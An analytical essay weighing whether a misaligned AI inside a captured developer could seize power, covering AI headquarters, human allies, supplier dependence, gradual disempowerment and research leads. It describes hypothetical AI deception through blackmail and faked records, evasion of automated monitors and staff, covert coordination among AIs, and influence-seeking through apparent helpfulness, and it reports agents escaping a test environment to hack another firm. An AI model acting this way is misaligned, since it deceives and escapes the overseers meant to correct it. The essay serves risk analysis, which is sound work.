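Karnofsky accepts that if the threat became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are. The AI would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property it controls where it can safely run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment.

The AI might get a headquarters through human allies. It would recruit them by deception, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment once it was in charge, then give them inventions to sell or instructions for making money. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names. The headquarters would belong to people on paper, so the authorities might find it very hard to detect.

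The AI might instead stay where it is. It could use security holes in its developer's systems to fake records, so that staff see agents working on profitable projects. Meanwhile, the agents would use the company's servers as their headquarters or send money to outside accounts to set one up elsewhere. An AI that has taken control of its developer is already close to this position.

A headquarters could then earn money, buy more property and computing power, and acquire enough weapons and allies to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. Karnofsky thinks people might see it gathering resources and behaving badly without grasping the scale of the threat.

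He doesn't think that restricting human-level AI to a small part of the world's compute would make us safe. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". An AI that broke into enough servers to make a few copies of itself could recruit a few people and rent more machines, and to outsiders this might look like a trading firm.

The false front would have to get past automated monitoring as well as the staff. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action by Anthropic's agents on the platform before the agent carries it out. In August it analysed over 1 billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or about one in 47,000. The cloud hosts might also notice, since OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

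A large separate headquarters would be hard to hide. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA GB300 Shows 20x Agentic AI Performance Gain Over Hopper* reports that one megawatt of a recent Nvidia system can run about 61,400 agents at once. Nvidia, which has an interest in the result, says the test used coding tasks and the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Li and Bye's projected hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on that model, 11 to 58 times as many as on the best models. At that ratio, a megawatt would run only about 1,000 to 5,500 of the most capable agents, and a million of them would need about 180 to 940 megawatts. The upper figure is nearly as much power as the New Carlisle site.

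A million agents on the cheaper model would be weaker, but they would need only 16 megawatts, which would be far easier to hide. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so a hidden site could soon run a great many agents as good as today's best. By then, the people looking for it should have better AI too.

### Bodies, rival AIs and warning signs

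Karnofsky argues that AI could be dangerous without a body because it could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and earn money through research and trading. Amodei adds that people already do plenty of things on behalf of someone they have never met. One developer's AI could do all of this alone, so the argument doesn't depend on what other AIs do. It is more convincing for tasks like renting a building, which plenty of people would do for an employer they had never met, than for fighting an army, which few would.

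One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, and this balance of power might stop any one system from winning. Karnofsky replies that if AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate, what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. This reply depends on the rivals' AIs being misaligned too, but the capture of one developer is evidence only about that developer's AI. On the figures above, OpenAI had about 7% of the world's AI compute. If the AIs running on the rest were equally able and worked for people, they would outnumber OpenAI's by about 13 to one.

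AIs from different companies might side with each other. Karnofsky expects them to have plenty of ways to communicate, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other. Amodei points out that AI companies use broadly the same training methods, which may fail in the same way, and that training is so expensive that every system might descend from a very small number of base models. If the failures are shared, the rivals' AIs may be no safer than the captured developer's.

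But AIs that fail in the same way may not have the same goals. Suppose two companies' training methods each produce an AI that cares only about getting high scores from its own developer. Both are misaligned, yet neither gains from the other's success, and either might expose the other if people offered a reward. They would also find it hard to trust each other, since an emailed invitation to revolt might come from a security team. Tools that let AIs verify each other's intentions would also help people check those intentions. Copies of one model would trust each other more easily, so the captured developer's most likely allies are copies of its own model.

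The AI might not need help from other companies' AIs if they couldn't stop it. Amodei warns that some technologies favour attack over defence, in which case even a small proportion of misaligned AIs could do damage that a larger number of loyal ones couldn't prevent. But this argument works only if the damage would leave the attacker in control.

Finally, some people expect warning signs early enough to act on. Karnofsky expects signs too, but compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, in which people quickly start fighting once they see a chance to coordinate and win. Until AIs saw such a chance, he thinks, misaligned ones would mostly behave, and a few incidents wouldn't persuade the world to stop using AI. For the comparison to hold, many AIs would have to act at the same moment. Copies inside one developer might manage that, but an uprising across several companies would need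 a signal that reached all of their AIs without alerting the people watching them.

Events in 2026 fit part of his forecast. Shirin Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The world kept using AI, but OpenAI responded to the warning, which a captured developer might not have done.

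## The case that a captured developer would stay dependent and could be contained

Sceptics can accept Karnofsky's millions of AI copies and still doubt that the copies could take anything over. The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did, but gradually, because its effects depend on people adopting it. The essay happened to come out two weeks after *AI 2027*, and readers have treated the two as rivals ever since.

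### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that the word "intelligence" conflates capability, which is what a system can do when someone gives it a task, with power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. An AI might draft a better war plan than any general, but it can't carry the plan out unless somebody gives it command of troops. The technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they expect control to stay mostly with people and organisations, and controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work.

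The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) draws the same distinction among people in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He points out that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Presidents get their power from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, and physicists don't run the world. Patel accepts that an AI could seek power, but he doubts that training it to be very good at coding gives it much of what it would need to gain power.

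In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. A captured developer's AI might make itself ten times better at research and still depend on an electricity company for power.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without making it share human goals, and that this doesn't look particularly hard. Assuming capture means giving up this part of their case, because such controls have already failed inside a captured developer. But they say that their arguments about safety and about slow adoption are largely separate, so the limits outside the company could still hold. The sceptical case for those limits combines arguments from dependence, competition and friction.

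### Dependence on suppliers

A developer's suppliers could stop its AI by cutting off service, without having to overpower it. An electricity company or a cloud host could halt the AI in minutes or hours. A chip maker's refusal would soon limit the AI's growth but would take years to stop it, because chips already installed would keep running.

In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a magazine interview, Ajeya Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who expects AI to need people for decades yet, stresses that much of what these people know isn't written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the factories.

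An incident in July 2026 shows the strength of this argument and its main weakness. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in an internal testing environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's networks. They never copied themselves off OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could have stopped them by switching off its own computers, but the attack went ahead because no human knew about it.

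Dependence would therefore rule out any takeover, fast or slow, that the suppliers knew about and opposed, for as long as the AI needed them. A secret takeover would still be possible, which is why Agent-5 in *AI 2027* hides its intentions and waits. If the AI needed tens of millions of workers, spread over many countries and employers, it would have to gain something close to the power of a government before it could force them to keep working. But the number of people needed could shrink, and Cotra says that once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern.

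### Rivals and defenders with nearly equal AI

Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink the world. He gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Britain grew powerful because it had many people like Trevithick, but the cleverest of them did not rule it. A captured developer would similarly be one clever company among several, and its inventions would also make its customers and competitors stronger.

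In one ending of *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, a company called FrontierAI makes a breakthrough in 2027. Rivals hire away its researchers, and within four months a competitor has an equally good model. The four-month figure comes from a fictional scenario, so measurements of real leads are a better guide to how long a developer could stay ahead. But the mechanism is plausible, because a captured developer would still employ people who know its methods and can resign.

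Defenders could also use AI. According to AI and Academia's *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack*, Hugging Face, a much smaller company than OpenAI, used another AI to defend itself. That is encouraging, although the attackers had already got in.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should avoid confining powerful AI to a few companies, since this creates single points of failure. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and recover from them. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes ways to improve resilience without drastic government powers and discusses why governments have been reluctant to pay for these measures. Some of the defences that would contain a captured developer are therefore still proposals.

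If rivals and defenders had nearly equal AI, competition would rule out a sudden, open seizure by a single developer, except where the technology strongly favoured attack. It would also make a secret attempt harder, because competitors have commercial reasons to investigate one another. But it would still leave at least three possibilities open.

- The developer might grow through ordinary business success. Thompson, a journalist, notes that on Narayanan and Kapoor's own reading of history it is normal for a new technology to produce monopolies, such as Standard Oil and AT&T, that governments have to deal with.
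- A government might remove the competitors itself, as in the story of the power-hungry chief executive.
- Competition might spread the danger. In the Centre for Future Generations' story, the matching model's safeguards fail, and criminals use altered copies to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. Nobody takes over, but a misaligned AI could find helpers and cover in that disorder.

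### Institutions that change at their own pace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the progress of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors review new work, illustrates these stages with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, using it to make a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor further divide diffusion into the time individuals need to learn a tool and the time organisations and laws need to change. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, and AI can't remove most of them by thinking faster.

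Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that thinking, writing and planning take up 80% of the time needed for a project, and AI does that part 1,000 times faster. The other 20%, which might be building work or a safety trial, takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 5.

Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the factor would be only 5. To go faster, the AI would have to shorten the physical work or persuade somebody to skip it.

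The economist Tyler Cowen applies this reasoning to whole economies. According to the summary of his talk in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), "human bottlenecks" will keep AI from raising growth beyond about 2.5% a year, up from about 2%. At 2.5%, an economy doubles in 28 years instead of 35. The robot economy in *AI 2027* would double in about one year on its own. Cowen's estimate is for an economy where people remain in charge and can refuse changes, so it is evidence against a rapid takeover through ordinary adoption, but not against one that begins with a virus.

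Government may be slower still. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous costs of not modernising it. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise forecasters who imagine that AI will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. They deny that human-level AI will lead to a bureaucracy without humans. If they are right, budgets, unions, courts and disputes between officials would still constrain an AI working in a ministry.

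But the evidence for friction also shows how a developer can reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 with a feature that chooses the model automatically, because users no longer had to change their habits. A change inside a hospital or an army would take more than a new default, though a supplier's update to software already in use there might not.

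Friction would rule out most fast takeovers, except those that bypass institutions, but it wouldn't rule out slow ones. It would also slow the response to a takeover. An agency that takes ten years to adopt a system may need years to remove it, even after learning that the system is hostile.

A delay helps only if somebody is likely to discover the capture in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering it in any given month. Stretching a takeover from six months to three years would then raise the chance of discovery from about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶) to about 84%. If the monthly chance were only 1%, the chance of discovery would rise from about 6% to about 30%.

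### When the owners of the obstacles trust the AI

Scott Alexander's reply for the AI Futures Project, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that AI will improve itself within two to ten years until it can do what sceptics call impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor think that limits outside the AI would still hold, but they acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan still defends the framework "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

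It is hard to tell whether such a discontinuity has begun. Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26% of its research and development suggests that it might have, but an August 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor (listed in *At a glance*) gives evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Both pieces of evidence are weak, because Anthropic is rating its own model and two cases are a small sample.

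A better reply does not depend on AI becoming vastly more intelligent than people. Nearly all of the obstacles above are people who can say no, and people who would refuse a company's human staff might not refuse an adviser they trust. Suppose the manager of an electricity company has the authority to cut off a data centre. She would refuse if the developer's sales staff asked her to ignore a regulator's warning. But if she had used the developer's AI to forecast demand for two years and it had nearly always been right, she might well ask it whether the warning made sense.

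Patel's account of power supports this reply. If power comes from having people's trust and authority over them, an AI that earned enough trust could gain power without inventing a weapon. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute similarly argues, in an essay discussed in *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025), that a tool gives power to its user, but AI will increasingly absorb power as it becomes more autonomous.

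Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, this offers little protection here, because the manager wants to keep a large customer who pays on time. The AI only has to give her a reason to do what already suits her.

Narayanan answers that people won't leave the most important choices to AI. In an interview quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he says AI will do any task people can specify precisely, but people will keep the tasks they can't specify because they worry about "unknown unknowns". This is probably true of many decisions, but the manager in the example does make the decision herself, and she gets it wrong because she relies on the AI for the facts. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a reader's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also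 points out that Narayanan imagines a future in which AI makes most of Tim Cook's decisions at Apple. If chief executives delegate that much, the people who could cut off a captured developer may delegate a lot too.

Trust can also make discovery less likely, since people who rely on an adviser have less reason to investigate it. If trust lowered the monthly chance of discovery from 5% to 1%, the chance that nobody noticed for three years would rise from about 16% to about 70%. The slow pace that reassures sceptics would then give people time to get used to the AI and come to depend on it.

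But the AI would have to earn this trust from many owners separately, and some of them would be taking advice from a competitor's AI. This would be easiest where one person's decision removes several obstacles at once, as when a President orders rival companies to merge. Winning over a chip maker in Taiwan, a cloud host with its own models and the government of China would be much harder, and a single scandal could cause all three to stop trusting the AI.

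## The case that power would be handed over, not seized

Karnofsky and the sceptics disagree about whether AI could win a contest with the people who run the power stations, chip factories and armies. Other researchers doubt there would be a contest. They expect people to give AI more and more authority because it is useful, until people can no longer take that authority back.

The general argument comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) is closer to the case of a captured developer, because in its second half some AI systems seek influence for themselves.

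### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, at least some of the time. Kulveit and his coauthors think this is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because none of these systems has ever been able to run without people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so most of the economy consists of people making things for other people.

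Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and keep them reasonably content. Even a dictator needs human guards, who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and staffed the security forces, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily. Culture also depends on people, since ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to die out with those communities. AI could keep such ideas in circulation without human believers.

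The closest thing to a test is the rentier state, whose government lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and that their citizens participate less in politics. They expect the same in a state that lived on AI profits. The comparison isn't conclusive, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens' taxes, though Norway still depends on its citizens for nearly everything else.

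Power could be handed to AI without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps AI out of its armed forces worries about its neighbours. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes such dangers as systemic, meaning that they can arise even if no single AI behaves badly.

For a long time the change might look like success. Kulveit and his coauthors describe a stage at which people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. If AI ever outbid them for land and energy until they struggled to afford necessities, that would happen later.

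### Dependence in both directions

A developer's AI needs electricity, chips and millions of workers, which sceptics count as a human advantage. But if people come to need the AI, cutting it off would hurt them too.

Suppose an official suspects that an AI is hostile and has to decide whether to shut it down. Let p be the probability that it is hostile, H the harm it would do if it kept running, and C the cost of shutting it down. If a shutdown would prevent the harm, it is worth doing when

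p > C ÷ H.

An official deciding whether to shut down an AI that may be hostile has to weigh the damage from the shutdown against the damage a hostile AI would do. If the shutdown would do 1% as much damage, a 1% suspicion is enough to justify it. If hospitals, payrolls and the electricity grid all run on the AI, and the shutdown would do 30% as much damage, she has to be 30% sure, which is 30 times the earlier threshold, even though the AI has done nothing to resist her.

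An official who thought humanity's whole future was at stake would set H so high that the formula would justify acting on almost any suspicion. In practice she would probably want more certainty than the formula requires, because acting would immediately hurt people she answers to, while the harm she feared would come later and might never come.

An AI that expected people to hand it power would have good reason to be helpful and none to threaten anyone. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects AI that seeks influence to get it at first by being useful and looking harmless. It might earn money for its owners, or recommend sensible policies so that more people consult it. Training may not weed out such AI, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Favouring AI that seems straightforward doesn't solve the problem either, because AI that seeks influence would then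 have more reason to seem straightforward.

A country can also become more dependent on AI before the AI is good enough to replace people. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon make obsolete. The country might then have too few trained people to fall back on, even if the AI never becomes as good as promised.

### Authority without force

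In the four-step argument, influence outside the developer has to become power over the people who hold physical force. On this view, those people would hand over most of that power themselves. A defence ministry that builds the AI into its command systems gives it a place in the chain of command, and the AI doesn't have to defeat or bribe anyone. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains much of its hold over Washington because officials choose to consult it.

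In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano said he would expect AI to end up running most of the militaries that matter unless people were very careful. He compared humanity's position to that of a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates are never carried out, and who still owns everything on paper but can't find out what is going on or whom to hold responsible.

Christiano's 2019 essay includes a military version, in which commanders issue an order and find that it is ignored. They panic and try to respond, but the response runs into the same problem because it depends on the same automated institutions. There may have been no fighting before that day. But Christiano told Filan that violent conflict could result if people were really unhappy and pushed back hard. He expects a quiet drift mainly because he doesn't expect them to do that.

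People might not resist handing over power because the figures they see look good. Christiano worries about AI that pursues whatever is easiest to measure. For example, a police force judged on reported crime could improve its record by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it, and AI would be very good at finding ways to do the second. A captured developer's AI could go further, because it would help produce the reports customers used to judge it.

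### What capturing one company would add

The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit describes requires neither a single company nor a plot. It would happen with 50 competing developers whose AI did exactly as it was told, and might happen faster, because competition drives it. The paper is therefore weak evidence that capturing one developer would lead to takeover. If people are going to lose their influence gradually anyway, a captured developer is only one of many companies selling the AI that causes the loss.

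Capturing a developer matters much more if it supplies most of the AI people rely on. Suppose five government agencies each take advice from one developer's AI, and any agency advised by a different developer's AI would notice something was wrong. If the agencies choose independently and the captured developer has 20% of the market, the chance that all five have chosen it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. With 80% of the market, the chance is about 33%. If one purchasing office chooses for all five agencies, the chance equals the developer's market share, 20% or 80%. A modest market share could therefore be enough if governments buy centrally.

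Capture also fills a gap in Kulveit's argument. If AI obeys its owners, it isn't obvious why they would lose power along with everyone else. The result might be rule by a few rich people, which would be bad but wouldn't be control by AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite a partial answer from Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite their strong starting position. But that power passed from some people to others. A captured developer's AI has goals of its own and would keep whatever authority its customers gave it, so the owners would lose power too.

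The handover would need time, though. Christiano writes in *What failure looks like* that if progress were fast enough, broad use of AI would become less likely and the same problems would occur inside one AI lab. A developer whose AI became superhuman within months would have few outsiders depending on it, so it would have to gain power some other way. The case for a handover is strongest if AI improves over years and a misaligned system goes undetected throughout.

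### Using several suppliers

Governments and companies could protect themselves by buying AI from several developers, and Christiano largely accepts that this would work against a single rogue system. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023), he imagines a world where AI runs factories and data centres, writes most code and advises the people who are still involved. AI also does most of the monitoring, because people can't keep up. He thinks one misbehaving system would not generally be a problem in this world, because the others would oppose it or alert people.

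He worries instead about many systems failing together, in a sudden uprising like the one Karnofsky describes. A war could set one off by making it harder for people to notice and respond, and a few early defections could persuade other systems to join. The easier it would be for the AIs to win together, the fewer early defections it would take.

This answer makes the one-company argument depend again on a strong assumption, that the rivals' AI is misaligned too. Christiano treats his conclusions as speculative and puts the chance of such outcomes in the tens of percent. Using several suppliers therefore looks like a good defence against capture of one developer, provided that the suppliers are separate, since two products with different names may run on the same developer's model.

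### Withdrawing after a scandal

Christiano gave Filan two reasons why it would be hard to take work back from AI, even though customers can stop using an AI that they learn has deceived them. People might have nothing else that worked as well, so they would find it very hard to coordinate on giving up AI. And by the time the problem was obvious, the AI might control the means people would have used to choose a replacement. He pictured 10 billion people trying to dismiss 100 billion AI workers.

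The world probably wouldn't give up AI altogether, because it would have no alternative, but customers could leave one developer for another. A company might need months to move its records and retrain its staff, but it wouldn't have to go back to doing everything by hand. Leaving would be much harder if the captured developer had no close competitor, or if the scandal made people suspect every developer.

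Training an AI in response to a scandal might also teach it the wrong lesson. Christiano thinks that if an AI wrecks a server and engineers train it not to, it could learn to behave well, or to misbehave only when nobody will be able to correct it. The two outcomes would look the same until it was too late. He adds in his 2019 essay that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, which might have persuaded them to act.

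In 2023 he doubted that people would give up language models even if one threatened to murder a user's family. The muted reaction to the Hugging Face break-in fits that prediction, but the incident did little obvious harm to the public. A scandal involving deaths, or the secret manipulation of a government, would be a harder test of his view.

### Whether slow change leaves time

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if a gradual handover of power gave people many chances to change course, they would have strong reasons not to use them. A country could require that humans make important decisions, or tax AI heavily, but it would give up growth and military strength by doing so. The more it gave up, the stronger the temptation to evade the rules would be. They therefore expect limits on AI mostly to gain time, and they stress that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the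 process.

Some remedies could weaken people's position in another way. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, nobody would go hungry, but people would rely on the state for their income when it no longer depended on them. They would have to trust it more just as it had less reason to serve them.

Christiano adds that there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really will be getting richer for a while. The change might also be fast. In 2021 he told Filan that his best guess was one to five years between AI that doubled human productivity and AI that made human labour basically obsolete. The gap would be far longer if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly institutions change.

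Kulveit and his coauthors cite the tobacco industry, whose economic power shaped both policy and culture for decades. Yet governments eventually restricted smoking, against the wishes of a rich industry and many of its customers. Those governments still needed healthy workers and the votes of people whose relatives had died, so the example supports both sides. While governments still need their citizens, they have reasons to correct such mistakes, even late. A captured developer would have to keep its capture secret for as long as governments had that need.

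## Whether a research lead could outrun rivals and defenders

A captured developer would need less time, and less trust from governments, to extend its control if its AI became far better than anyone else's. Competitors can contain it only if they stay close behind, and they might not be able to if AI speeds up AI research. The leading developer has the best AI, so its research would speed up more than its rivals' and produce better AI, which would speed up its research further. A lead of a few months could grow until neither rivals nor the people who defend computer networks could catch up.

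### How a lead of months becomes a lead of years

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues use a "progress multiplier" to compare the pace of research with and without AI help. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. In August 2027 the American leader, OpenBrain, has a multiplier of 25. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind and has a multiplier of 10. If an "ordinary month" is a month of research without AI help, the gap grows every calendar month by

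25 − 10 = 15 ordinary months.

DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, meaning it has just reached the point OpenBrain reached two months ago. If OpenBrain did research at 25 times the ordinary pace throughout those two months, its lead is equal to 50 months of ordinary research, or more than four years.

A rival two months behind a leader with the same resources would follow the same path and stay two months behind. But when AI speeds up research 25-fold, two months bring as much progress as 50 months without AI help, so the gap in ability can widen even if the lag stays the same. DeepCent has fewer chips than OpenBrain, yet its lag grows only from two months in August to three in November, while OpenBrain's research multiplier rises to about 50.

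Small multipliers widen a lead only slowly. Suppose the leader has a multiplier of 1.5 and its rival 1.3. The gap then grows by 0.2 ordinary months each month, or 2.4 in a year. A rival could make that up by hiring a few of the leader's researchers, having one good idea or stealing a model. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies who already have inside access copy OpenBrain's model in under two hours.

In Kokotajlo's account, the figure of 15 needs to be reduced because the multiplier applies only to better algorithms, which provide about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithmic half, the gap grows by about 7.5 months of total progress each month.

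Second, research can run into limits. Suppose that current methods can yield only another 60 months of ordinary progress beyond OpenBrain's position. At a multiplier of 25, OpenBrain reaches that limit in 2.4 months. DeepCent starts 50 months behind, so it has 110 months of progress to make, which takes 11 months at a multiplier of 10. OpenBrain's lead peaks at 86 months of ordinary progress, then shrinks to nothing over the next 8.6 calendar months. Unless OpenBrain found a new method with higher limits, it would have less than a year to do something its rivals couldn't undo.

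### Why experiments limit the speed-up

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which ties up chips for hours or weeks no matter how fast the researchers think. In the story, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think 50 times as fast as people, which makes them equivalent to 15 million researchers. But they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because OpenBrain doesn't have enough compute to run all the experiments they want.

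Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer a way to estimate the size of this brake. If a company spends its money sensibly, the share of its research budget that goes on an input shows how much research effort responds to that input. For example, if researchers' pay is a third of the budget, 1% more researchers produce about a third of 1% more effort. A third is roughly what one estimate they cite gives for the cost of training models. If that share stayed the same, a thousandfold increase in researchers with no extra compute would multiply research effort by

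1,000^(1/3) = 10.

The true figure could be lower, since each extra researcher adds less when researchers are plentiful and chips are scarce. It could be higher if AI were good at choosing which experiments to run.

Compute therefore strongly influences who pulls ahead. On the same assumption, a company that doubled its compute would multiply its research effort by about 1.6. DeepCent progresses at half OpenBrain's speed even with a stolen model, mainly because it has half the compute. The White House in the story considers seizing the data centres of OpenBrain's American competitors, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. A captured developer's AI might gain more by persuading a government to do that than by running more copies of itself.

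A misaligned AI might not want the fastest possible research, because a more capable successor with different goals would threaten it much as it would threaten people. Agent-4 starts with no better understanding of how to shape an AI's goals than humans have, and it must solve that problem before it can safely build Agent-5. An AI that couldn't solve it might slow research, and then its developer's lead would stop growing.

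### How close the developers are now

Judging by public models, leads appear to be short. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, no model since GPT-4 has led the index for anywhere near as long. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the top model changed 17 times, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. Some of those changes may have been between two models from the same company, so a company's lead could last longer than a model's.

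Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also finds that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, and that this gap has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023.

Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the differences between advanced models may narrow and that its safety measures could slow it down relative to less careful competitors, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80% of its revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, so a captured developer that fell behind would soon lose customers.

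A lag measured in months can understate the gap in ability. Epoch AI puts the average rise in the best public score at 14 points a year since September 2024, so a four-month lag should equal about 5 points, but the gap between open and closed models has averaged 8 points. The best closed models may have improved unusually fast in 2026. If so, rivals fell further behind in ability even though they stayed roughly the same number of months behind.

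Public rankings also leave out models that developers have not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that without these models, one could still explain the recent progress as a single jump. A captured developer that stopped releasing its best models could be far ahead without the rankings showing it.

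METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look so far at a developer's internal pace. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. Anthropic had reported in September that it saw no sustained doubling, and its document on the Haiku 5.5 model gave a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

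The estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the test scores, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but a captured developer could give the same reason for hiding how far ahead it was.

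METR compared Anthropic with its own past, but Anthropic's lead widens only if it is moving faster than its rivals. If they are still moving at the old pace, Anthropic gains a month of ordinary progress on them every month. If they are moving at 1.8 times the old pace, it gains 0.2 months. We can't tell from the figure of 1.4 which case is closer to the truth. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two explanations from METR for why that figure is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. Rivals are also using AI for research. Cunningham and his coauthors quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

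*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic claims Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development. That share alone doesn't explain a doubling of research speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Most of the gain would have to come from AI helping people with work they still lead, and Anthropic's staff told METR much the same.

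### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

A company can double its research speed without widening its lead over competitors. Cunningham and colleagues, who include researchers at METR and several universities, look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with the same number of human researchers and the same amount of compute. If two companies have equal resources, the leader pulls away when better AI speeds up research enough to sustain this acceleration. When the effect is weaker, new ideas get harder to find faster than better AI can compensate, and the follower's AI slowly catches up in relative terms.

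In their model, acceleration is self-sustaining when three quantities multiply to more than 1.

1. The return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. The writers put this at about 1, since both have roughly tripled each year.
2. The proportion by which research effort rises for each extra point on Epoch's index, which nobody has measured well.
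3. The number of points a developer gains when its algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. They estimate this at 6.5.

The second quantity must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so a model that scores one point higher would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

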